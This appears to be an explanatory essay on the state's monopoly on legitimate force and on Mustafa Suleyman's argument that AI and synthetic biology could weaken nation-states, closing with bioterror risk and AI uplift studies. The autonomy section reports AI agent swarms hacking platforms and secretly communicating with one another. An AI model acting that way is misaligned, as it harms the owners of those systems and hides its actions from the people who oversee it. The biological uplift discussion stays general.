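# Nation-states as the ultimate seat of power, and whether advanced AI could threaten their authority

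## What it means for a state to hold ultimate power

A nation-state rules a fixed territory and claims to act for the people who live there. About two hundred nation-states now control almost all of the world's land, and their governments make the laws, collect the taxes and command the police and armed forces. Plans to control dangerous materials, such as enriched uranium or smallpox samples, nearly always rely ultimately on state officials who can inspect, fine, seize or arrest. Most plans for controlling artificial intelligence also rely on them.

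Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that AI and synthetic biology (designing or redesigning organisms) could take ultimate power away from states. In his view, this would break the "grand bargain" in which citizens grant the state a monopoly on force and expect order and public services in return. Whether that could happen depends on what this power consists of and how states acquired it.

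### Weber's definition

Most discussions start from *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber (1919). Weber defined the state by its characteristic tool, physical force, rather than by its goals. He described a state as a community of people that, in a particular territory, "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force".

A state claims authority over everyone on its territory, unlike a church, which has authority over its members wherever they live. Weber used "legitimate" to describe force that people consider rightful, without judging whether they are correct. He listed three grounds for that belief: long tradition, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and belief in the validity of legal rules. Modern officials rely mainly on legal rules. For example, people pay a tax inspector they have never met because they accept the law that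 created the inspector's job.

Others besides the state also use force, but in Weber's account they have a right to it only as far as the state permits. A security guard, a boxer and a homeowner who fights off a burglar all use force with the state's permission. A robber uses it without permission, but claims no right to it, and the police may lawfully go after him. The serious challenge to the state comes from a rival who punishes people without its permission and whom people obey. In the fuller translation of *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber says that force is "not the normal or the only means" of the state, only the means specific to it.

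The word "successfully" is easy to overlook, but it makes statehood depend on facts that can change over time and that can hold in the capital but not in a border province.

Some writers doubt that a state needs a monopoly on legitimate force. *Rethinking the Nature of States and Political Violence* (2021), a review essay on books that argue against political violence, standing armies and the police, concludes that one can conceive of a state without that monopoly. That may be true, but a state can abolish its army and still keep the monopoly. Costa Rica abolished its army in the late 1940s, and its government still decides who in the country may carry a gun or arrest somebody. Weber's definition is about this right to authorize force.

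### Force, legitimacy, sovereignty and capacity

Discussions of state power often conflate four things. Force is the ability to hurt or stop people. Legitimacy is people's belief that someone has the right to rule them. Sovereignty is final authority inside a territory, and freedom from outside authority over it. State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, for example by taxing, policing and inspecting. A government can have some of these and lack others. Taiwan's government taxes, polices and defends its territory competently, though few other governments recognise Taiwan as a state. Somalia's government has recognition and a seat at the United Nations, but the armed group al-Shabaab collects taxes across much of the south.

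In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two things people mean when they call a state powerful, and political scientists still use the distinction. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A Roman emperor could have a man nearby killed on a whim, but his orders reached the provinces slowly and often weren't fully carried out. A modern democratic government can't execute its critics, but it can tax almost everyone's income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

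The two kinds of power vary independently, so Mann distinguished four types of state. He presented them as ideal types that some real states approximate.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, Persia, Assyria | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

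Mann suspected that despotism reduced the reach of authoritarian states somewhat, since neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. But despotic and infrastructural power are not entirely separate. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on the same concepts, raises the possibility that infrastructural power is used for despotic ends, especially in wartime. A population register that a democracy builds for pensions is just as useful to any later government, including a despotic one. The article adds that firms and civic groups can use the channels of infrastructural power to contest what the state is doing.

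Mann also distinguished military force from rule, unlike Weber, whose wording he thought came too close to equating the two. Armies control everyday life only near their bases and along their supply routes. Farther out, they can send expeditions to punish people, and fear of this makes people pay tribute and avoid open rebellion. Mann's modern example was Britain's Falklands campaign. Britain could defeat Argentina, and could do it again, but could not provide the islands with a political future. The same distinction applies to arguments that some new weapon will bring states down, because a group that can wreck a power station from a distance has gained the ability to punish a town, but not necessarily to govern it.

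On Mann's account, any edge states have in that job comes from how they are organised. The state is the only organisation that is centralised over a bounded territory and has authority over everything inside it. General Motors, by contrast, controlled the making of its cars, and parts of its workers' lives, without governing the land around Detroit. Mann could find virtually no techniques that only states possess. Officials in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamia, for example, developed writing to keep their accounts, and it then served the bureaucracies of the first empires. But by around 1000 BC simpler alphabets and parchment had spread it to traders and village priests, and the small trading peoples who used it came to rival the empires.

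### How the territorial state won

Rulers turned feudal kingdoms into states without planning to. They were only trying to fight wars effectively against many competitors, as Labaree (2021) puts it in *The State as Organized Crime*, a commentary on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. The essay Labaree discusses, Tilly's (1985) *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, gives the best-known account of how war led to states. Tilly likens European rulers to racketeers who sell protection from a danger they partly create, and describes war and state-building as protection rackets "with the advantage of legitimacy".

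A king who wants to beat a neighbour needs soldiers, cannon and fortresses, all of which were getting more expensive in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Plunder and loans will pay for a campaign or two, but bankers want to see a steady income, which means taxes. The king then needs officials to find out who owns what, collect the payments, keep the records and deal with people who refuse. He also has to disarm the local lords, who would otherwise tax the same peasants first or shelter them from his collectors. And because people resist taxation, sometimes with riots, he has to make concessions, such as assemblies that vote on taxes and courts that hear complaints. The tax office, the courts and the assemblies remain after the war, so the king starts the next one better able to raise money.

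The size of a state's administrative apparatus depended on how hard it was to raise money. Tilly contrasted Brandenburg-Prussia, which built an immense bureaucracy to extract a large army from a poor country, with England, where a commercial economy let a fairly small fiscal apparatus raise a great deal. He also cautioned that this account does not apply everywhere. Many states that became independent in the twentieth century got their weapons and training from foreign patrons, so their rulers never had to strike the same bargains with taxpayers. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, can avoid much of the bargaining for a similar reason.

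War alone does not explain why territorial states prevailed, because other kinds of organisation could fight too. The Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns, beat the king of Denmark in a war that ended in 1370. Venice held an empire in the eastern Mediterranean. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, treats the late Middle Ages as a contest between territorial states, leagues of cities and city-states, three new forms that all sought to profit from growing trade and clear away the feudal patchwork of tolls, coinages and local laws. By the mid-seventeenth century, the leagues and city-states were in marked decline.

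Spruyt gives three economic reasons why territorial states prevailed over leagues of towns. First, they were better at stopping free riders. A town in a league could enjoy trading privileges that the others had fought for without sending ships itself, whereas a king could make every town pay. Second, they lowered the cost of doing business, since one authority could impose a single coinage and set of weights. Third, they could make binding commitments. A king's treaty bound his subjects, but the Hanseatic League could not bind its towns in that way, and for a long time it would not even give the English a full list of its members.

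Recognition then reinforced the advantage. City-states had borders, so territorial states could deal with them as smaller versions of themselves, and some lasted for centuries. According to notes on Spruyt's book *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, the Hanseatic towns saw that their League's lack of borders was a problem and planned a tighter association modeled on the more successful form, but the League broke up. The Holy Roman Emperor, like the pope, claimed an authority over Christendom that in principle had no territorial limit, which was incompatible with a system of rulers who treated one another as equals within fixed borders. The overseas empires of the European states lasted much longer, and when they collapsed in the twentieth century, their colonies became territorial states as well.

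How much a new technology threatens states depends partly on which of these accounts is nearer the truth. If states won because they were the best at war, then cheap and powerful weapons in other hands threaten the basis of their power. Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, rejects that explanation as insufficient. If he is right, a challenger that can win fights must also make people contribute, keep its promises, and get existing states to deal with it. The two accounts overlap, since an army also needs someone who can stop free riding. In both, the state's victory depended on circumstances, and Spruyt says outright that it was not inevitable.

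### A company with an army

The English East India Company was a business that acquired most of the powers of a state. Queen Elizabeth I granted it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and later charters let it raise troops, coin money and make war. In 1757 its forces defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. From then on the Company ran Tilly's cycle on behalf of its shareholders, using land taxes to pay soldiers who conquered more land to tax. By the early 1800s it had an army of roughly 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

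Parliament took over the East India Company in stages. In 1772 the Company ran short of cash and asked the British government for help. The government lent it money, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which gave ministers a say in how the Company ran India. An act of 1784 set up a government board to supervise the Company's political decisions. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833, leaving it as a kind of contractor for governing India. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled. The next year Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown, and in 1874 the Company ceased to exist.

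The East India Company had force, territory and, in India, a great deal of capacity to govern, but in Britain it had no sovereignty of its own. Its charter came up for renewal, its directors and their property were in London within reach of the law, and it relied on the Royal Navy and on public credit. The Hudson's Bay Company, which governed a vast part of what is now Canada, was in the same position. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* describes it as raising militias, enforcing laws and negotiating with indigenous peoples under authority granted by the British Empire. It too eventually surrendered its land to the Crown.

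The British state's absorption of the East India Company offers only limited reassurance to those who worry about companies outgrowing governments. It took 85 years, from the first act regulating the Company to the final transfer of its powers to the Crown. During that time, men who had made fortunes in India bought seats in the Parliament that was supposed to supervise the Company. The people of Bengal lived under Company rule and had no say in these events. The Company was based in London, where the British state could eventually take control of it, but the Mughal emperor had no means of doing the same.

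### Where the monopoly is missing today

The monopoly on legitimate force is still incomplete. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which negotiates with armed groups to reach civilians, surveys its own offices about those groups every year. Its latest estimate, in *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025), is about one person in forty worldwide and 30 million more than in 2021. Of the 204 million, 74 million live under the full control of an armed group. The other 130 million live where a group is violently trying to replace the state's authority, and in many of those places neither side reliably provides health care, schooling or identity papers.

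*ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (Bamber-Zryd, 2025) reports that more than half of the people living in areas that armed groups control or contest are in Africa. In the Americas, 33 million people live in contested areas and only 2 million under a group's full control, which suggests that a group can deny a state its monopoly without replacing it. Of the groups that control or contest territory, 81% have done so for at least four years.

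Many of these groups govern to some extent. Some 68% of them impose or provide security, half collect taxes, and a third settle disputes or run some form of justice. Only 15% provide health care, 13% education and 4% legal documents, and these are typically groups that have held territory for a long time. This order fits Tilly's account of how states formed. The figures come from what ICRC staff know through their work, not from a census, and changes in method account for much of the drop in the number of groups counted, from over 450 in 2024 to just over 380. Even so, they are evidence that states have already lost authority in some places, and that groups which tax and punish usually take over there.

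### What a state's power depends on

To hold ultimate power in its territory, a state needs superior force, suppliers, people's cooperation, control of its own decisions, and independence from other states. AI could affect each of these in a different way.

A government must be able to defeat any rival, though it need not be able to prevent every attack. Because superior force is relative, a government can lose that ability without losing a single soldier if others become stronger cheaply. Mann's history of writing suggests that useful techniques tend to spread. AI techniques can spread very fast because some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them.

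Weber sorted states by whether the ruler's staff owned the means of administration, like a vassal who brought his own horses and weapons, or worked with equipment that belonged to the ruler. In his account, modern states formed as rulers took control of those means. AI pushes a little in the other direction, because private companies build most frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and own most of the compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI). A ministry that relies on these companies depends on equipment it doesn't own, as a ruler once depended on his vassals' horses and weapons.

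A state needs cooperation from the people who fund it and the people who carry out its orders. Weber thought the whole state apparatus would collapse if officials did not carry out instructions they disagreed with, and he noted that salaries and social honour keep them obedient as much as belief does. Needing all these people has also limited what rulers can do, since soldiers can refuse to shoot and clerks can stall. AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many-step tasks by themselves. A government that gave them enough of its work would have fewer people to persuade.

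A state can have all of that and still be controlled by someone else. Mann noted that a bureaucracy has a high capacity to organise but cannot set its own goals, so much depends on who does. Weber's example was the American party boss of his day, who made no speeches but supplied votes and money and told the speakers what to say. The offices and laws stayed the same, but the decisions came from elsewhere. In a government that runs on AI, an inner circle of officials, a company or, conceivably, an AI system could have the same kind of control.

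External sovereignty is independence from other states, and many governments have only ever had part of it. Mann wrote in 1984 that the superpowers could install friendly regimes and destabilize hostile ones, but could not make those regimes follow their wishes closely. Foreign-made AI could give a powerful state more precise control than a coup does, because a country that runs its tax office and hospitals on models from abroad can do so only as long as the supplier's government allows it.

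## The argument that AI and synthetic biology weaken the state

Suleyman combines several of these dangers into one argument. Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave*, use the word "wave" for the worldwide spread of a generation of technology that starts from a new general-purpose invention. They think AI and synthetic biology are starting another one. Their first chapter outlines the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

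1. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and they spread.
2. AI and synthetic biology will spread too, and four features (asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy) make them unusually hard to contain.
3. The nation-state is the most important actor in containing technologies.
4. AI and synthetic biology will weaken nation-states, which are already fragile, through new kinds of violence, misinformation, lost jobs and accidents.
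5. In the longer run they will both concentrate power and disperse it, which will strain the state further.

Therefore, the state will be weakest just when people most need it to contain technology.

Some libertarians in the technology industry would welcome a weaker state, but Suleyman would not. According to survival8's *The Grand Bargain (Ch9)* (2026), a blog summary of the book's ninth chapter, he cites Syria as an example of what happens to people when a state fails.

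### Why the technologies are hard to contain

Containment, in Suleyman's sense, is the ability to monitor, curtail, control and, if necessary, shut down a technology. Few regulators have that much power over anything they regulate, and inventors have even less once other people are using their invention. Suleyman (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, an excerpt from the book, suggests that the designers of the atomic bomb could no more have prevented a nuclear war than Henry Ford could prevent car accidents.

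Premise 1, that useful technologies get cheaper and spread, is a generalisation from history. Suleyman's examples run from pickaxes to planes, and he finds that attempts to hold a technology back have mostly failed. One such attempt, cited in Worley's review of the book (also titled *The Coming Wave*), was the Ottoman Empire's effort to restrict printing in Arabic. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. More than eighty years after the first test, only nine states have them, largely because making the material for a bomb takes big, expensive plants.

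In a summary of their book *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman accept that the most powerful technologies used to cost so much that only governments and a rich elite could build them, but they expect almost everyone to have access to the new ones. Their prediction is more convincing for using AI than for making it. Anyone with a phone can use a strong model, but training a frontier model takes huge data centres that few companies can afford. A government may therefore find it much easier to control who makes frontier models than who uses them, at least until a developer publishes a model's parameters. In synthetic biology, the equipment is also getting cheap. Suleyman writes that a DNA printer costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a bench in a garage.

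He also thinks that too many people have reasons to keep developing the technology. Governments fear falling behind their rivals, companies want profits, researchers build careers by publishing, and some scientists want glory. SuperSummary's *The Coming Wave*, a study guide to the book, recounts his example of China, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player of the board game Go, in the town of Wuzhen in 2017. The Chinese government then announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A government that expects its rivals to race has a reason to race too, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

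The four features in premise 2 make things harder still. Asymmetry means that small groups can do much more damage to large opponents than they could before. Suleyman's example is a band of software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers who rigged drones with small explosives during Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and destroyed Russian vehicles and a supply base. It's an odd example of states losing power, because the volunteers were fighting to save their own state. They showed that a large army can lose its advantage over a smaller one, which is different from a government losing its authority over its citizens.

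Hyper-evolution is improvement so fast that laws and institutions can't keep up. Bhaskar and Suleyman point out that AI models grew from hundreds of millions of parameters to trillions in a few years. Omni-use means that one technology has many uses, so a government can't easily ban the harmful ones without affecting the rest. DeepMind's Gato, a single AI system, could do six hundred tasks. *Four features of the coming wave that make containment challenging*, a reader's notes on the book, points out that an AI system that looks for medicines can also find poisons.

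Autonomy is the ability to act without a person approving each step. Much of what Suleyman wrote about it in 2023 was a forecast. In the Fortune article *Microsoft AI chief*, Herrera (2026) reports that swarms of AI agents have since hacked online platforms, including the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, and secretly communicated with one another on message boards.

### How the state would weaken

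Suleyman includes managing technology in the grand bargain, because citizens also expect the state to use new technologies well and limit their harmful side effects. A state that fails to contain a dangerous technology therefore breaks its side of the bargain and gives people less reason to accept its authority.

He thinks many states are already in poor shape. SuperSummary lists his reasons: since 2010 more countries have moved away from democracy than toward it, trust in government has fallen, especially in America, and inequality has fed resentment. He uses the term "fragility amplifiers" for the effects of AI and synthetic biology that would weaken such states further.

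Each amplifier affects a different part of the state's power. New kinds of violence undermine its promise to keep order. In May 2017, for example, the WannaCry ransomware locked computers in hospitals across England and Scotland, forcing staff to cancel thousands of appointments. Misinformation undermines the state's legitimacy, because people who can't agree on what happened will struggle to agree on who won an election. Lost jobs strain the budget, because people without wages pay less tax and need more help. Accidents, such as the escape of an engineered organism from a laboratory, cost the government money and reduce public trust in it.

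A state could probably survive any one of these shocks. The greater danger is that several come close together, each leaving the government with less money and trust to deal with the next. But Suleyman does not predict that states will fall. In a summary of the chapter on fragility amplifiers, survival8 notes that the National Health Service recovered from WannaCry and that the chapter is about amplification rather than collapse.

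Suleyman had been warning about job losses for years before the book. He once told a dozen of the technology industry's most influential founders and executives that AI would replace much routine mental work, and showed them a still from *The Simpsons* of the townspeople charging with clubs and torches. "The pitchforks are coming," he said. His audience was unmoved. He calls this reaction pessimism aversion, the tendency to look away from conclusions that seem too dark.

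Suleyman bases premise 5, that power will both concentrate and disperse, on the internet. Gardels, in *Containing AI In Open Societies*, quotes the book's line that "Social media created a few giants and a million tribes." AI could concentrate and disperse power in the same way, and not only over information. At one extreme, companies would become as powerful as the East India Company was, and authoritarian governments would watch everybody. At the other, small communities would use cheap technology to supply their own power, schooling and defence, and would stop needing the state. Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for Diplomatic Courier in October 2023, highlights Suleyman's word for the second outcome, "Hezbollahization". Hezbollah, an armed movement and political party, has run its own army, clinics and schools in Lebanon.

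### The dilemma and the ten steps

Suleyman expects that unless these technologies are contained, someone will eventually use them to cause a catastrophe. Shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, he attended a university seminar where a professor said that one person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The other attendees disputed this, but a government that believed it would have a strong reason to watch anyone who might try. Since almost anyone might, it could end up watching the whole population, an outcome Suleyman calls dystopia.

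He doesn't think giving up the technologies would solve the problem. They are too valuable for any country or company to abandon alone, and he thinks societies that stop innovating tend to collapse. He uses "the dilemma" to mean that catastrophe or dystopia may result either from the new technologies or from their absence. He hopes for a "narrow path" between openness and closure, but thinks it gets narrower as the technologies get cheaper.

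The claim about stagnation is the weakest part of the argument. A country that banned one dangerous line of research, such as making viruses more contagious, would still have plenty of other science to pursue.

Suleyman proposes ten steps for staying on the narrow path, starting with the technology itself and working outwards. Developers would build in technical safety measures, and auditors would check their systems. Governments would buy time for regulators and better defences by using chokepoints, the scarce inputs or intermediaries through which they can control a whole technology. Critics would help build the technology instead of only commenting from outside, and companies would change their structures and incentives so that they race less. Governments would license and monitor developers, sign treaties and perhaps create new global institutions. Technologists would adopt a more cautious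 culture, and social movements would press for change. The tenth step is to make the other nine work together.

Chokepoints, licences and treaties all need governments. Audits and corporate reform would probably need laws too, since some companies won't volunteer. So about half of the programme relies on states, which Suleyman expects to become weaker.

### What the best case is for

He also sets a high standard for that institution. According to survival8's summary of chapter 9, containment requires states that work extremely well and have legitimacy, expertise and the ability to coordinate. Suleyman also wants these states to be democracies. In the first chapter he says that the world urgently needs a way to control the wave while keeping the safeguards of the democratic nation-state, and that nobody has one. Together these requirements make up the best-case assumption that the states facing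 these technologies are cohesive, competent liberal democracies able to coordinate.

The best-case assumption is a condition for the hopeful ending, not a forecast, and each part of it rules out a different failure. A competent but undemocratic state might contain the technology by watching everyone, which is the dystopia. A democracy too divided to act would let the technology spread. A united and competent democracy that couldn't coordinate with other countries might make its own laboratories safe and still be harmed by a pathogen or an AI model released abroad.

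Suleyman's experience of government gave him little confidence in it. At the UN climate talks in Copenhagen and in London's city government, he saw well-meaning people fail to agree even when they were supposed to be on the same side. Facebook, meanwhile, gained 100 million users in a few years. Two slow institutions are weak evidence, and governments can move much faster when they feel threatened. But the further real states fall short of the best case, the stronger Suleyman's warning becomes and the less likely his ten steps are to work, so pointing out their failings doesn't rebut him.

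### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if states are the main hope for containment and the new technologies do weaken them, states need not collapse or even lose ground, because they can use the same tools. Police can use AI to trace attackers, tax offices to find hidden income, and health ministries to spot outbreaks early. A state's power depends on its strength relative to its challengers, so Suleyman needs to show that the challengers gain more.

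Most of the four features give little reason to think that AI and synthetic biology weaken the state. Governments can use omni-use or autonomous systems as well as anyone else. Hyper-evolution favours whoever adapts fastest, which often isn't a government, though a rich one can buy what it was slow to develop. Asymmetry is the strongest support for the argument, and it mainly helps attackers. A single engineered pathogen could start a pandemic, and the United States and Israel have fired $3 million missiles at cheap drones. But Mann's point about armies applies here too, since people who can badly hurt a state can't necessarily govern in its place.

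Premise 5 has a different problem. Power can concentrate and disperse at the same time, as when one company trains a model that a billion people use, but the two trends call for opposite remedies. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government might license AI developers, ban open-weight models and track who orders DNA. Those measures give more power to the government and to the few companies that can afford to comply. To stop power from concentrating, a government might break up large companies, limit its own surveillance and encourage open-weight models, but open-weight models make dangerous tools easier to get.

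A government can do some of both. For instance, it could keep records of DNA orders and require the police to get a court's permission before searching them. Gardels thinks that both the giants and the tribes need checks and balances, and that democracies must renovate their institutions first. That is a reasonable aim, but it leaves open how much of one danger a country should accept to reduce the other.

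The argument is also unclear about which states are in danger. Suleyman expects AI to strengthen authoritarian governments, and an authoritarian government that can watch all its citizens has gained state capacity. In survival8's summary of the chapter on the future of nations, the state under strain from above and below is the liberal democratic nation-state. At most, then, the argument supports the claim that AI endangers liberal democracies, and the nation-state as a form of rule could remain strong.

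Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in *The Coming Wave*, a review for the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, accept Suleyman's account of the containment problem but think he turns to the wrong institution. They argue that containment has to be international, because no single country can contain American or Chinese advances that almost anyone can eventually use. They also think it requires states to give up some sovereignty, and that states choose to be rivals and could choose otherwise. Suleyman's ten steps already include treaties and global institutions, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. But the review brings out a point that Suleyman leaves in the background, which is that successful containment might itself reduce the state's final authority, though by consent rather than defeat.

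Other reviewers doubt either the danger or the remedy. Worley, a captain in the US Air Force, thinks the book overstates the threat, says too little about synthetic biology and neglects the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. Societies have often adapted, and people have wrongly predicted the end of the state before. Suleyman replies that such doubts usually come from pessimism aversion. That may explain why some people dismiss a warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is right, and anyone could say the same of the critics of any gloomy forecast. He needs to show that hyper-evolution will bring shocks faster than states can adjust.

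Andrew Gregory, features editor of Raspberry Pi's official magazine, found the book "ultimately unconvincing". He expected AI to produce winners and losers, as new technology always does, but no disaster on a civilisational scale. He objected partly that the dangers belong to products nobody has developed yet. That objection is weaker now. In 2023 Suleyman predicted that AI would reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years, and in September 2026 he told Fortune that models write flawless code and break into computer systems. This supports his view of how fast AI would improve, but it is much weaker evidence for his view of what happens to states.

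Worley also calls most of the ten steps "largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost involved. Huminski finds them generally sensible, but expects politics and rivalry between countries to leave room only for containing the damage afterwards. As an example of the political obstacles, the US House of Representatives had no Speaker when his review came out. Suleyman partly agrees with both of them. His first chapter ends by saying that containment doesn't look possible and yet must be, which shows how much he thinks depends on containment but gives no reason to expect it.

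### A warning from inside the industry

Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection AI, when the book came out, and he admits in it that he is biased about whether the subject matters. He has watched the technology develop from closer than almost anyone, but an AI executive benefits when people believe that AI will transform the world, and licensing rules can protect large companies from small competitors. His premises could still be true, but they need support from people with less at stake.

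Suleyman moved to Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI unit. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI at first limited what he could do there, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). In November 2025 he became head of a new team working on superintelligence, which he describes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) as AI that goes far beyond human performance. He says in *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025) that his aim is a version that stays controllable and serves humanity.

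*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep humans in control, and quotes Suleyman calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". He had joined the race anyway, which is a fair example of his own claim that hardly anyone with a chance to build these systems will decline to.

During 2026 his warnings shifted from the state to humanity in general. Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) covers one from September. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also criticised the AI company Anthropic that week, saying that AIs are not conscious and that the way Anthropic trains its model Claude could make AI impossible to control.

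Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that by late November Suleyman was agreeing with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that AI must answer to democracy and had accused rival executives of relying on slogans. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that Suleyman went further in an interview on 30 November, saying companies should "stop entirely" if they can't align a model, which means making it reliably act as people intend.

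In the book, Suleyman had thought moratoriums unlikely because neither states nor companies would give up so much by themselves. A rule that applies only to models nobody can align is narrower than a general moratorium, but someone has to decide which models qualify, and a company that has spent billions on a model is badly placed to judge. When Microsoft published a code of conduct in September, Suleyman called for AI companies to coordinate and to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties". He told Herrera that obstacles remained, including finding a neutral evaluator, agreeing on its role and settling the details with regulators.

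Companies that agree to slow down together may also break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding, so AI executives have said they would need the government's consent. Herrera reports that President Trump dismissed the safety concerns that same weekend and called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated. Suleyman's argument is about states that become too weak to contain a technology, but the American government was strong enough to help with a slowdown and its president saw little need for one.

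## Small groups and engineered pathogens

The professor who told Suleyman's seminar that one person could probably kill a billion people was talking about engineered pathogens. No attack has ever killed close to that many people. Nearly everyone who has killed on a huge scale has done it through an organisation. The extremists behind the Rwandan genocide of 1994 needed soldiers, militias, local officials and a radio station to kill more than half a million people. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, in an attack he spent years preparing and carried out alone.

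Organisations are hard to hide because they have to recruit, pay and direct people, any of whom may refuse, boast or go to the police. Even governments have needed a large staff to make biological weapons. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

A contagious pathogen copies itself, so the number of victims doesn't depend on the number of attackers. Synthetic biology also lets people build a virus without a sample of it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) point to two early warnings in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Scientists rebuilt the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly.

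AI might supply some of the knowledge that used to require a team. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking for a law on synthetic DNA orders. Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted the letter's warning that the knowledge barriers keeping biological weapons from bad actors may "meaningfully erode".

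### A simple model of the risk

A short formula shows why the number of people who are able to attack matters so much:

*successful attacks per year = people able × share willing × chance of success*

Here the share willing is the fraction of able people who try in a given year, and a successful attack is one that kills a great many people. The figures below are made up to show how the formula behaves.

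| People able | Share willing | Chance of success | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a million | 10% | one in 10,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | one in a million | 10% | one in 10 years |
| 1,000,000 | one in a million | 0.1% | one in 1,000 years |

In the second row, a thousand times as many people can attempt an attack as in the first, though they are no more malicious or competent. A successful attack, which a civilisation might never see at the first rate, becomes an event most people would see in their lifetimes. At a rate of one successful attack every ten years, the chance of at least one in any given decade is about 63%.

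The third row is there because the first two probably exaggerate the change. If AI makes a million novices barely able to attempt an attack, they will fail much more often than the thousand experts. The formula also treats the three factors as independent, and they may not be. Someone who spends ten years becoming a virologist has a career to lose, and colleagues who may notice odd behaviour, so the share willing could be higher among newcomers.

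### Aum Shinrikyo

The best historical test is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, including some science graduates. Estimates of its wealth range from several hundred million dollars to a billion. It had its own laboratories and several years to work.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme harmed no people, as far as anyone knows. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* describes how the sect sprayed botulinum toxin near Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace and American bases in 1990. The toxin was so crudely produced that it was harmless, and no one noticed the attacks. In 1993 the sect released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Residents complained of the smell and some pets died, but no one was hurt.

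The sect had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the main study of the sect's weapons work, drew on interviews with members. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the study, explained the difference between the sect's chemical and biological work in remarks reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Aum could buy equipment but not this practical skill.

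Aum is only one case, though, and Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts just one other known attempt by a non-state group or individual to make and spread weapons of this kind. That was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent them, though some experts still doubt it. If the FBI was right, a single trained insider did more harm with biological weapons than a rich sect did. Bleek also notes that Aum kept trying after repeated failures, so a similar group with better advice might have continued until something worked.

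Fear of Aum led to some bad forecasts. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. About 25 years later, none had occurred. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that confidently name a date, but very few people had the skills to carry out such an attack during that period.

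### What the uplift trials found

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet. On tasks done at a computer, the uplift is large. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use such knowledge. Novices with large language models (LLMs, the AI behind chatbots) outperformed those with only the internet, and outperformed experts on some tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, lists this one as having 57 novices and a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy.

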